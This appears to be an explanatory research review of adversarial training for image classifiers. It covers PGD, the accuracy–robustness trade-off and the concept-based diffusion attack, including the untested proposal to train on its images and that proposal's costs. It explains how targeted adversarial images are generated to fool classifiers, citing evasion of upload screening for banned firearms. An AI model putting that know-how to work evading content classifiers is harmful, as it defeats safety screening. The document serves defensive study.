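# Adversarial training against generated adversarial images: what it protects and what it costs in accuracy

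## Adversarial images, adversarial training and the loss of accuracy

An adversarial image is a picture built so that people label it correctly but an image-recognition program labels it wrongly. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such pictures while training the program and train it to label them correctly. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) rates this as the most effective defence available but names two limitations: the program becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures, and protection against one kind of attack carries over poorly to others.

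Generative models make both limitations more pressing because they can produce new pictures that fool a program. But the vocabulary, the theory and most of what researchers know about adversarial training come from work on an older, narrower attack, which changes the pixels of an existing picture by tiny amounts.

### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers, and there are ten possible labels, such as cat, truck and airplane. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The loss is close to zero when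 the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. To train the classifier, developers compute the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, then move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeat this many thousands of times.

The same calculation works on the picture. An attacker holds the weights still, computes how the loss changes as each pixel changes, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. With no limit on the change the attacker could simply paint a truck over the cat, which would prove nothing, so researchers cap it. In the most common version no colour value may move by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255 that stores each colour value. The largest single change has a name in mathematics,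 the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and an attack under such a cap is a norm-bounded attack. (The $\ell_2$ norm, also common, limits the overall size of the change instead.) The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around the picture. It then computes the gradient, moves every colour value up or down by a small fixed step, whichever raises the loss, and pulls any value that has strayed beyond $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. These moves repeat a set number of times:

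$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on single pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD comes close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. That is an empirical finding, and they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

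### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest expected loss over pictures drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. Developers take a batch of pictures, run PGD on each against the current weights, and then update the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Each update changes the weights, so the old attacks are out of date and the next batch needs new ones. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture on CIFAR-10, which makes each update take several times as much computation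 as an ordinary one.

If training brings the inner loss close to zero for every picture, no change within $S(x)$ can fool the classifier. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S(x)$, so the choice of that set determines what the training protects against. Training on a weak attack protects poorly even against changes inside the set. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a one-step attack with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of pictures it produced, did badly on ordinary pictures and had no robustness against PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, although they could learn the task from ordinary pictures.

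### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked test pictures, and it means little unless the attack is named. Ideally, it would be the share of pictures for which no allowed change produces a wrong label, but nobody can search every allowed change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One defence on the list had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% once researchers had added further attack runs.

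Accuracy under attack also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim classifier, including its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image against a different classifier and hopes it also fools the victim. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 50.0% of images correctly under a white-box attack of seven PGD steps. Its accuracy rose to 64.2% when the attacker ran PGD on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. A defence can therefore look strong just because its designers tested it against an attacker who knew little.

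Attack papers tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that fool the classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, so the success rates of the two types are not directly comparable.

### The size of the cost

The network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy against a 20-step white-box PGD attack was 45.8%.

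*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists 84.62% clean accuracy and 55.27% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations capped at the usual 8/255. A conventionally trained network of the same family has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by about ten points and raises robust accuracy by about fifty-five, though training on millions of extra generated images has since reduced the loss of clean accuracy considerably.

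*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared each of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, where possible, with a conventionally trained network of the same or a closely related design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 among exact design matches. Only two robust classifiers beat their counterparts, both by less than half a point. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the conventional figures come from other people's training runs, but there is little doubt that the robust classifiers are less accurate on clean images.

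### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, which is surprising at first because correctly labelled adversarial images add difficult, varied training data, and more varied data usually helps. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training did improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added more images, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Mixing clean images into each batch did not prevent the drop.

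"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" explains the loss of accuracy with a small mathematical model. There are two equally likely classes, say cats ($y = +1$) and dogs ($y = -1$). Each sample has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all of them works very well. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around a mean of 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

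Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, here 0.06. This barely changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, but it can move the mean of a cat's weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, the same as a dog's. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

One might hope for a cleverer classifier that is both accurate and robust, but in this model there is none. A cat after the attack has a strong feature that (usually) points to cat and weak features that point to dog. So does an unattacked dog whose strong feature happens to be wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, and every time it answers "cat" it is right about the attacked cat and wrong about the ordinary dog. From this follows the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues: a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy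 of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

If $p = 0.95$, five in 100 ordinary samples have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta = 0.01$) can make only one error in those 100, so it can follow the strong feature in at most one of the five. Among 100 attacked samples, 95 show the same conflict between strong and weak features, and the classifier will again follow the strong feature in at most one case out of five. It therefore gets at most 19 of them right, which matches the formula, $0.01 \times 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19$. In the other five attacked samples, every feature points to the wrong class, so getting those right would lower clean accuracy further. The ceiling on robust accuracy is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95%, so raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the ceiling by 76 points. A classifier that ignores the weak features reaches 95%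 on both measures.

The result depends on several assumptions. The strong feature must be imperfect, since the conflict disappears when $p = 1$. The attacker must be able to move each weak feature by at least $2\eta$. The distributions of the weak features in the two classes must overlap, as normal distributions always do. Tsipras and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. This may not be true of real pictures, since people seem to manage both. They reply that part of a network's accuracy may still come from fragile features that people ignore, and that adversarial training would remove that part. A rival explanation attributes the loss to training pictures that have been altered beyond what could naturally occur.

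### The reply from separability

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into image data. If any two pictures with different labels lie at least $2r$ apart, where distance again means the largest difference in any one colour value, a classifier can assign each picture to the class with the closest member. A picture moved by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label cannot change. This classifier therefore makes no errors on the original pictures or on pictures moved by less than $r$.

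Yang and colleagues then measured that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack moves a value by 0.031. Their argument requires the distance to be more than twice the size of the attack, and here it is nearly seven times as large. The smallest ratio was about three, for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the distance was 0.094 and the attack size 0.031 after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy pictures. Handwritten digits and a subset of ImageNet also met the requirement. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues uses a model in which the classes overlap, so it does not apply to separated data. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a product of current training methods.

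The existence proof is sound, but the measurements support it less firmly than they appear to. The proof concerns every picture that could occur, while the measurements cover a finite collection, as Yang and colleagues note. A finite sample from the Tsipras model would pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness conflict in that model. In 50,000 samples with 10,000 weak features each, any two from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack moves features by only 0.06. The samples look widely separated because nearly all points are far apart in high dimensions.

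The proof also doesn't show how to train such a classifier, because it assumes that the full extent of each class is known. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 83.51% of the test pictures, a gap of 16 points, compared with six after ordinary training. They interpret this as a failure to generalise, which better methods might fix. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised clean test accuracy to 85.20%, still below the 93.81% from ordinary training. Whether robustness must reduce accuracy in principle remains an open question, but adversarial training did reduce it in these experiments.

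### Images with no limit on the change

Everything so far assumes a cap on pixel change, but attackers can ignore it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and Shu, 2018) drops the cap. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any picture that people label correctly and the classifier does not, however far it is from any existing picture. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) writes the set of such examples as $\{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of pictures under consideration, $f$ is the classifier and $o$ is the judgement of an oracle, in practice a person.

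That oracle is harder to provide without a norm bound. Under a bound, the altered picture keeps the label someone has already given the original, because a change of 8/255 per colour value is too small to turn a cat into a dog. Without the bound, there may be no labelled original nearby, or no original at all. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* when they designed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack succeeded only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

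*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial pictures more strictly, requiring more than a clear label. Its definition, which covers only pictures made by altering an existing one, also requires that people rate the result as no more tampered-with than real pictures, within a small tolerance. Six unrestricted attacks, three based on colour changes and three on diffusion models, all failed this test with 346 participants. The attacks may still be useful, since a picture can look doctored and still plainly show a bird, but the result shows that an attack's designers can assume little about what people see. For adversarial training the label matters most, because a generated picture that no longer matches its label trains the classifier on an error.

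Two types of generative model supply most of these pictures. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing pictures for them to be classified as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers added to real pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps, often guided by a label or a written description.

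A GAN builds a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. The term also refers to the compressed description of a picture that many diffusion models work on. Both kinds of code are usually far shorter than the list of pixels, and a small change in the code tends to alter something meaningful, such as hair colour, whereas a small change in the pixels would only add faint noise. An attacker can therefore search over codes instead of pixels. Song and colleagues chose a class for a GAN to draw and searched for codes whose pictures the victim classifier put in a different class. Human judges confirmed that the pictures showed the intended class. The pictures fooled classifiers with strong adversarial training, as well as defences with a mathematical guarantee against norm-bounded attacks.

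Neither side of the dispute over separability covers an attacker who may change an image by any amount. Distance between classes does not stop this attacker, and the bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies only to small shifts in individual features. Their mechanism might still operate if a generator can redraw the features that help a classifier on ordinary images, but this needs to be tested by experiment. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) widens the search further by replacing the single original image with a distribution of images of the same concept.

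## The concept-based attack and the untested proposal to train on it

Andi Zhang, Xuan Ding, Steven McDonagh and Samuel Kaski presented *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* as a poster at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Their attack uses a few photographs of one particular object, such as a long-eared corgi, to generate new pictures of it in other poses and surroundings. A person still recognises the corgi, but the classifier returns a wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "hamster". The researchers suggest training classifiers on these pictures as a defence and warn that this may lower accuracy. They did not test the defence or its effect on accuracy.

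### Attacks as probability distributions

The attack builds on an idea from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, who treated an attack on a single image as a matter of drawing samples from a probability distribution. They began with a common way to pose a targeted attack. Given an original image $x_{\text{ori}}$ and a wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$, the attacker looks for an image $x$ that minimises

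$$\mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c\, f(x, y_{\text{tar}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance from the original, and $f$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to fooling the classifier relative to staying close to the original.

To turn this into a distribution, give every image a weight equal to the exponential of minus that sum, so that images with a low total get a high weight. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the weight splits into two factors:

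$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{e^{-c f(x, y_{\text{tar}})}}_{p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})} \cdot \underbrace{e^{-\mathcal{D}(x_{\text{ori}}, x)}}_{p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})} .$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives more weight to images that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and the distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives more weight to images close to the original. An adversarial image needs a high value of both. With the usual logarithmic loss, $p_{\text{vic}}$ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label raised to the power $c$. The concept-based experiments used $c = 30$, so an image with a probability of 0.9 for the wrong label has about 45 million times the weight of an image with 0.5. An attacker can sample from $p_{\text{adv}}$ using Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with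 a little random noise added at each step.

Older attacks correspond to simple choices of distance. A squared $\ell_2$ distance makes $p_{\text{dis}}$ a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on the original image. The hard cap $\varepsilon$ of a norm-bounded attack corresponds to a distance of zero inside the allowed range and infinity outside it. This makes $p_{\text{dis}}$ constant inside the range and zero outside it, and a targeted version of PGD searches the range for the image with the highest $p_{\text{vic}}$. Niven, in *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety*, an announcement from the researchers' own hub, describes the pixel-level attack as the special case in which the concept is a single image. The pixel-level attack also requires a simple distance, because an attack on a single image can use a much richer distance.

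Zhang and colleagues built such a distance by fine-tuning a generative model on the original image, so that an image counted as close if the model was likely to produce it. For handwritten digits, they trained the model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of one digit. They tuned each attack so that people still read about 90% of the altered digits correctly, then tried it on an adversarially trained network. PGD produced the chosen wrong label in 25.3% of cases and the new attack in 100%, though the new attack reached 100% only because they kept sampling and discarded the failures. On ImageNet photographs, where any wrong label counted, the new attack succeeded against ResNet-50, a widely used network, in 84.5% to 91.3% of cases, depending on $c$. Viewers who saw the original beside the altered photograph misidentified which was altered 25% to 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected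 from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone, without keeping the samples close to an original image. An ordinary digit classifier yielded vague shapes, but an adversarially trained one yielded clear digits of the target class. The robust classifier gives a high score for "3" mainly to images that look like a 3, which is desirable. But an attack that targets "3" therefore tends to add traces of a 3 to the picture. Enough of these traces make the original label wrong, which is a risk for anyone who wants to train on the results.

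### From one image to many images of one object

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* keeps the formula and replaces the original image with a set $\mathcal{C} = \{x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}\}$ of images of the same object:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}).$$

With $K = 1$, this is the single-image attack. Some attackers care about keeping the particular object recognisable, such as the researchers' example of someone selling a banned firearm on a platform that screens uploads with a classifier. Buyers need to recognise the exact model of gun but care little about the background.

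The photographs came from DreamBooth, a public collection with five or six photographs of each of 30 objects, such as dogs, toys, vases and candles. The backgrounds varied too little, so the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, on each object's photographs, had the language model GPT-4o write descriptions of varied scenes, and generated 30 new pictures per object. They left out four objects that were hard to describe in text or needed different settings, leaving 26. Finally, they fine-tuned another diffusion model, which takes no text, on each object's 30 pictures. This model supplies $p_{\text{dis}}$.

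To make an adversarial picture, the attack runs the fine-tuned model from pure noise through 250 denoising steps and adds a push from the classifier at each one. Suppose that the model would normally draw the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The attack estimates what the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ will look like, computes the gradient of the loss for the wrong label on that estimate, and draws instead from

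$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu - \frac{c}{T}\, \Sigma\, \nabla f(\hat{x}_0, y_{\text{tar}}),\; \Sigma\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Each push is small, and the diffusion model keeps correcting the picture towards something it would plausibly produce.

The researchers drew ten candidates for every pair of object and wrong label, and kept the one for which the classifier ranked the wrong label highest. Ties were common because the classifier often ranked the wrong label first for several candidates. A "conservative" rule broke ties by choosing the candidate with the lowest probability for the wrong label, which only just fools the classifier and usually looks most like the object. An "aggressive" rule chose the one with the highest probability.

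### Why a wider concept is easier to attack

Images close to one photograph of a corgi on a lawn all show nearly the same scene, and few of them come near what a classifier would call a hamster. Some other pictures of that corgi will come nearer, such as one where the dog is curled up in straw and half hidden. Allowing any picture of the corgi makes the set of acceptable pictures larger, so it overlaps more with the set that fools the classifier.

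A theorem in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* makes part of this precise. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another, which is zero when the two are identical. Let $p$ be any distribution and $q$ a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Theorem 1 states that $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ falls as $\sigma^2$ grows, as long as $\sigma^2$ is below $\mathbb{E}_p[(X-\mu)^2]$, the average squared distance of $p$'s samples from $\mu$. The proof takes one line of algebra, because only two terms of the divergence depend on $\sigma^2$:

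$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(X-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the average squared distance is 100, the two terms add up to 50 when $\sigma^2 = 1$, 3.6 when $\sigma^2 = 25$ and 2.8 when $\sigma^2 = 100$, then rise to 3.1 when $\sigma^2 = 400$. In the attack, $p$ is the victim distribution and $q$ is the distance distribution. Pictures that fool the classifier should lie further from the object's typical picture than the object's own pictures do, so the condition holds and widening $q$ brings the two distributions closer.

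The theorem assumes that both distance distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, but distributions of photographs are not Gaussian. It also covers only the width of the distributions. A larger cap $\varepsilon$ would widen the distribution too, but eventually the pictures would no longer show a corgi. The concept-based attack can widen the distribution and still show the corgi only because its generative model varies the pose and background, which the theorem does not cover.

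The researchers also used their models to estimate the effect of a wider concept. They could not calculate the divergence for either model, because that requires a sum over all possible images, but they could calculate the difference between the one-image and 30-image models because the sum is the same for both and cancels. The average difference favoured the 30-image model for all 26 objects. For four of them, including a plush wolf and a plush bear, the reported spread across target labels was larger than the average difference, so the advantage probably did not hold for every label. The researchers also measured the divergence in the opposite direction, $KL(p_{\text{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\text{vic}})$. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so these figures are separate evidence for the overlap and do not confirm the theorem. The success rates are more direct evidence than either measurement.

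### How often the attack succeeds

The researchers combined 26 objects with 30 wrong labels drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000, which gave 780 pictures for each attack they compared. An attempt counted as a success only if the victim classifier ranked the chosen wrong label first. These are the white-box success rates on five classifiers:

| Victim classifier | Single-image attack | Concept-based attack |
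|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.23% | 97.82% |
| MobileNet v2 | 51.15% | 97.31% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.38% | 94.74% |
| ViT-Base | 63.85% | 85.51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 61.28% | 94.23% |

The gap between the columns remains when each attempt uses a single candidate instead of the best of ten. In that setting, the concept-based attack succeeded on ResNet-50 in 81.41% of cases and the single-image attack in 26.03%. But the two attacks differ in fine-tuning time as well as in the number of images. The concept-based model had about eight hours of fine-tuning and the single-image model about 20 minutes, because longer training on one image makes a diffusion model collapse.

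Adversarial training gave ResNet-50 very little protection, lowering the success rate of the concept-based attack by less than four points. This would be expected if the network had trained on norm-bounded attacks, since a new picture of a corgi differs from an existing one by far more than a small cap allows. However, *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* does not report which attack or cap size was used in training, so a reader cannot judge how robust the network was to begin with. The single-image attack did slightly better on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary ResNet-50.

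Five annotators judged whether each adversarial picture showed the "same item" as a reference picture. They accepted 96.5% of the conservatively selected pictures, 88.1% of the aggressively selected ones and 80.4% of those from the single-image attack. The study used only the ordinary ResNet-50 as victim. Nobody has judged the pictures that fooled the adversarially trained network, although the findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that these would contain the most traces of the target class. An automatic similarity score was only slightly lower for them (0.806 against 0.828 with conservative selection), which is reassuring but doesn't replace human judgment.

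The pictures rarely made another classifier return the chosen wrong label. Among those built against the ordinary ResNet-50 with aggressive selection, DenseNet-161 had the highest rate, at 2.82%. With conservative selection, no network exceeded 0.26%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 returned the chosen label for 1.15% of the aggressively selected pictures and none of the conservatively selected ones. An EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to raise clean accuracy, returned it for 1.41% of the aggressively selected pictures.

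The researchers explain the low transfer rates with the same two distributions. Each classifier has its own $p_{\text{vic}}$, and the pictures of the corgi that fool one classifier mostly don't fool another. Attacks that transfer well tend to add visible features of the target class, which would change the identity that this attack is supposed to preserve. If odd poses and misleading backgrounds caused most of the errors, other classifiers trained on the same photographs should often make the same mistake. They rarely do, so much of the effect probably comes from patterns specific to the victim's weights, which the 250 gradient pushes add to the picture. Shared cues may still contribute, since DenseNet-161 had the chosen label among its top ten for 19.62% of the aggressive pictures, against 1% by chance.

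### The proposal to train on these images

In an appendix on countermeasures, *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* lists adversarial training on concept-based images as a direct and general mitigation, along with detectors for AI-generated images. The researchers add that "this may come at the cost of reduced baseline model accuracy", but they did not run this training or estimate the loss.

The suggestion goes back to Zhang and colleagues' work on the single-image attack, where they wrote that adversarial training depends on knowing the form of the attack in advance. They argued that their attack got past robust classifiers because the developers had trained on conventional adversarial images, and that developers who expected the new attack could train on its images instead. They compared the result to a game of rock-paper-scissors. They expected training on every known type of attack to lower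 accuracy, because it would take the training data too far from the original distribution. They left the size of that trade-off to future research.

Searches up to December 2026 found no later experiment that trained a classifier on concept-based adversarial images. Recent work on adversarial training uses diffusion models for other purposes. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use them to generate extra training images and train the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model, which improves robustness. In both training and their main test, they still attack the classifier with imperceptible changes to the pixels.

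It is hard to predict whether accuracy would fall as expected. Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on how far the adversarial images are from ordinary ones, and by some measures concept-based images are close. On one automatic scale of image quality, the conservative images scored 63.7, the clean reference images 65.1 and the single-image attack's images 58.2. But good-looking images can still be unusual data. Two generative models in succession shaped these images, which show 26 objects in scenes that a language model invented. They also contain whatever patterns the attack added.

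### The training objective

Neither proposal specifies how the training would run, but the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues needs only one substantial change. In place of the small range $S(x)$ around a training image, the attacker may use $S(\mathcal{C})$, the set of all pictures that people would accept as showing the object. Developers would presumably keep ordinary images in the mix as well:

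$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{C},y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(\mathcal{C})} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversarial images count, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Whether an image belongs to $S(\mathcal{C})$ depends on human judgement, so the fine-tuned diffusion model has to substitute for that judgement.

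The attack then fits the inner problem well. Suppose the attacker chooses a whole distribution $q$ of pictures and pays a penalty for straying from what the diffusion model would produce:

$$\max_{q}\; \Big\{ c\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big] - KL\big(q \,\|\, p_{\text{dis}}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{C})\big) \Big\}.$$

By a standard result, the best choice is $q(x') \propto p_{\text{dis}}(x' \mid \mathcal{C})\, e^{c L(\theta, x', y)}$. This is the attack's formula, except that it rewards any error rather than one chosen wrong label. Developers could use this untargeted version, or keep the targeted attack and pick a random wrong label for each picture. Sampling from the concept-based attack is therefore a reasonable counterpart to running PGD inside the training loop.

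### Finding the correct labels

The targeted attack needs only a wrong label, but training needs the correct one, and some of the 26 objects may not have a correct ImageNet label. ImageNet has classes for backpacks, candles, teapots and vases, but none that plainly fits a toy robot, a toy monster or a poop emoji, and a plush sloth is arguably not a sloth. Dogs are difficult for another reason. ImageNet divides them into more than a hundred breeds, so somebody has to identify the breed of each dog. One of the objects is a border collie, and "collie" is among the 30 wrong labels. If a generated picture of the border collie drifts slightly toward a collie, it may still count as the "same item" even though its correct label has become doubtful.

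A developer could avoid some of this by choosing concepts to match the labels. The method allows a concept to be a whole class, such as all teapots, instead of one particular teapot. In a system that recognises individual people or products, each identity already has its own label.

Even then, some pictures would no longer match their labels. If the annotators' verdicts carried over directly, about 27 of the 780 conservative pictures and 93 of the aggressive ones would be wrongly labelled. In a training batch made up half of aggressive pictures, about 6% of the labels would be wrong. The true figure could be lower, because the annotators were told to reject pictures whose colours had clearly changed, and a change of colour doesn't make a label such as "corgi" wrong. It could also be higher, because they were asked only whether the item was the same, and a picture can contain the right teapot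 and also a pizza, which is another of the 30 target labels.

The attack also tends to select mislabelled pictures. If the diffusion model generates a "corgi" that looks more like a hamster, the classifier will correctly label it a hamster, the loss for "corgi" will be high, and the attack will count the picture as a success. Searching for high loss therefore collects the generator's mistakes along with the classifier's. This may partly explain why the judges rejected more than three times as many aggressive pictures as conservative ones. As training makes the classifier more robust, its real errors become rarer, so mislabelled pictures could make up a growing share of what the attack finds.

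### Keeping the images up to date

Concept-based images take too long to generate afresh for every batch, as developers do with PGD. Developers could instead generate a fixed set once and train on it throughout. But an image built for one network almost never works on another network of the same design, so it may also stop working on the original network once training has changed the weights enough. The classifier would then have learned to handle the fixed set while remaining vulnerable to newly generated images.

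This inference has two weak points. First, a network after a few updates is much closer to its earlier version than to a separately trained network, so the pictures might keep fooling it for some time. Second, the published figures count only cases in which the second classifier returned the attacker's chosen label. A picture is still useful for training if the classifier gets it wrong in any way, and *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* does not report how often that happened.

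Pictures chosen by the conservative rule have fewer wrong labels, but they only just fool the classifier, so a small change in its weights during training may be enough for it to classify them correctly. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from one to ten under this rule, the share of pictures for which DenseNet-161 had the chosen label among its top 100 fell from 53% to 41%. Pictures chosen by the aggressive rule should stay useful for longer, but more of them would have wrong labels.

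### The computing cost

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* reports that generating each adversarial picture takes 75 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a high-end processor for AI work. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so making one adversarial picture for each would take 96 million seconds, or about 26,700 GPU-hours, which is three years on a single H100. ImageNet models are commonly trained for 90 passes through the data. Standard adversarial training makes new pictures on every pass, which would bring the total to 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 100 days on a thousand H100s.

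It is unclear whether the 75 seconds covers all ten candidates or only one. If it covers one, ten candidates take ten times as long. If it covers all ten, developers could draw a single candidate in about a tenth of the time, and the attack would still succeed about four times out of five against an ordinary ResNet-50.

Generating the 30 pictures for each concept also takes about 20 minutes, and fine-tuning takes another eight hours. Covering one object for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would add about 8,300 GPU-hours. One object per class is unlikely to be enough, because a classifier trained on hundreds of pictures of one long-eared corgi may not learn much about other corgis.

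A first experiment could be far smaller. Making a thousand adversarial pictures of each of fifteen clearly labeled objects, and fine-tuning an existing classifier on them, would take about 440 GPU-hours. Making the pictures five times, to keep up with the classifier as it changes, would take about 1,700. Developers could measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, they would need to fine-tune a second classifier on pictures of the same objects generated without the attack, since generated data alone might change the accuracy. To test whether the protection extends to other objects, they could run new attacks using objects held back from training.

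## Training on adversarial images that stay close to natural ones

Researchers have trained classifiers on adversarial images that they found by searching the codes of a generative model. In the two main experiments, clean accuracy mostly went up. The usual explanation is that the search finds pictures that could have occurred naturally, so they act as extra training data. Nobody has yet trained a classifier on concept-based images.

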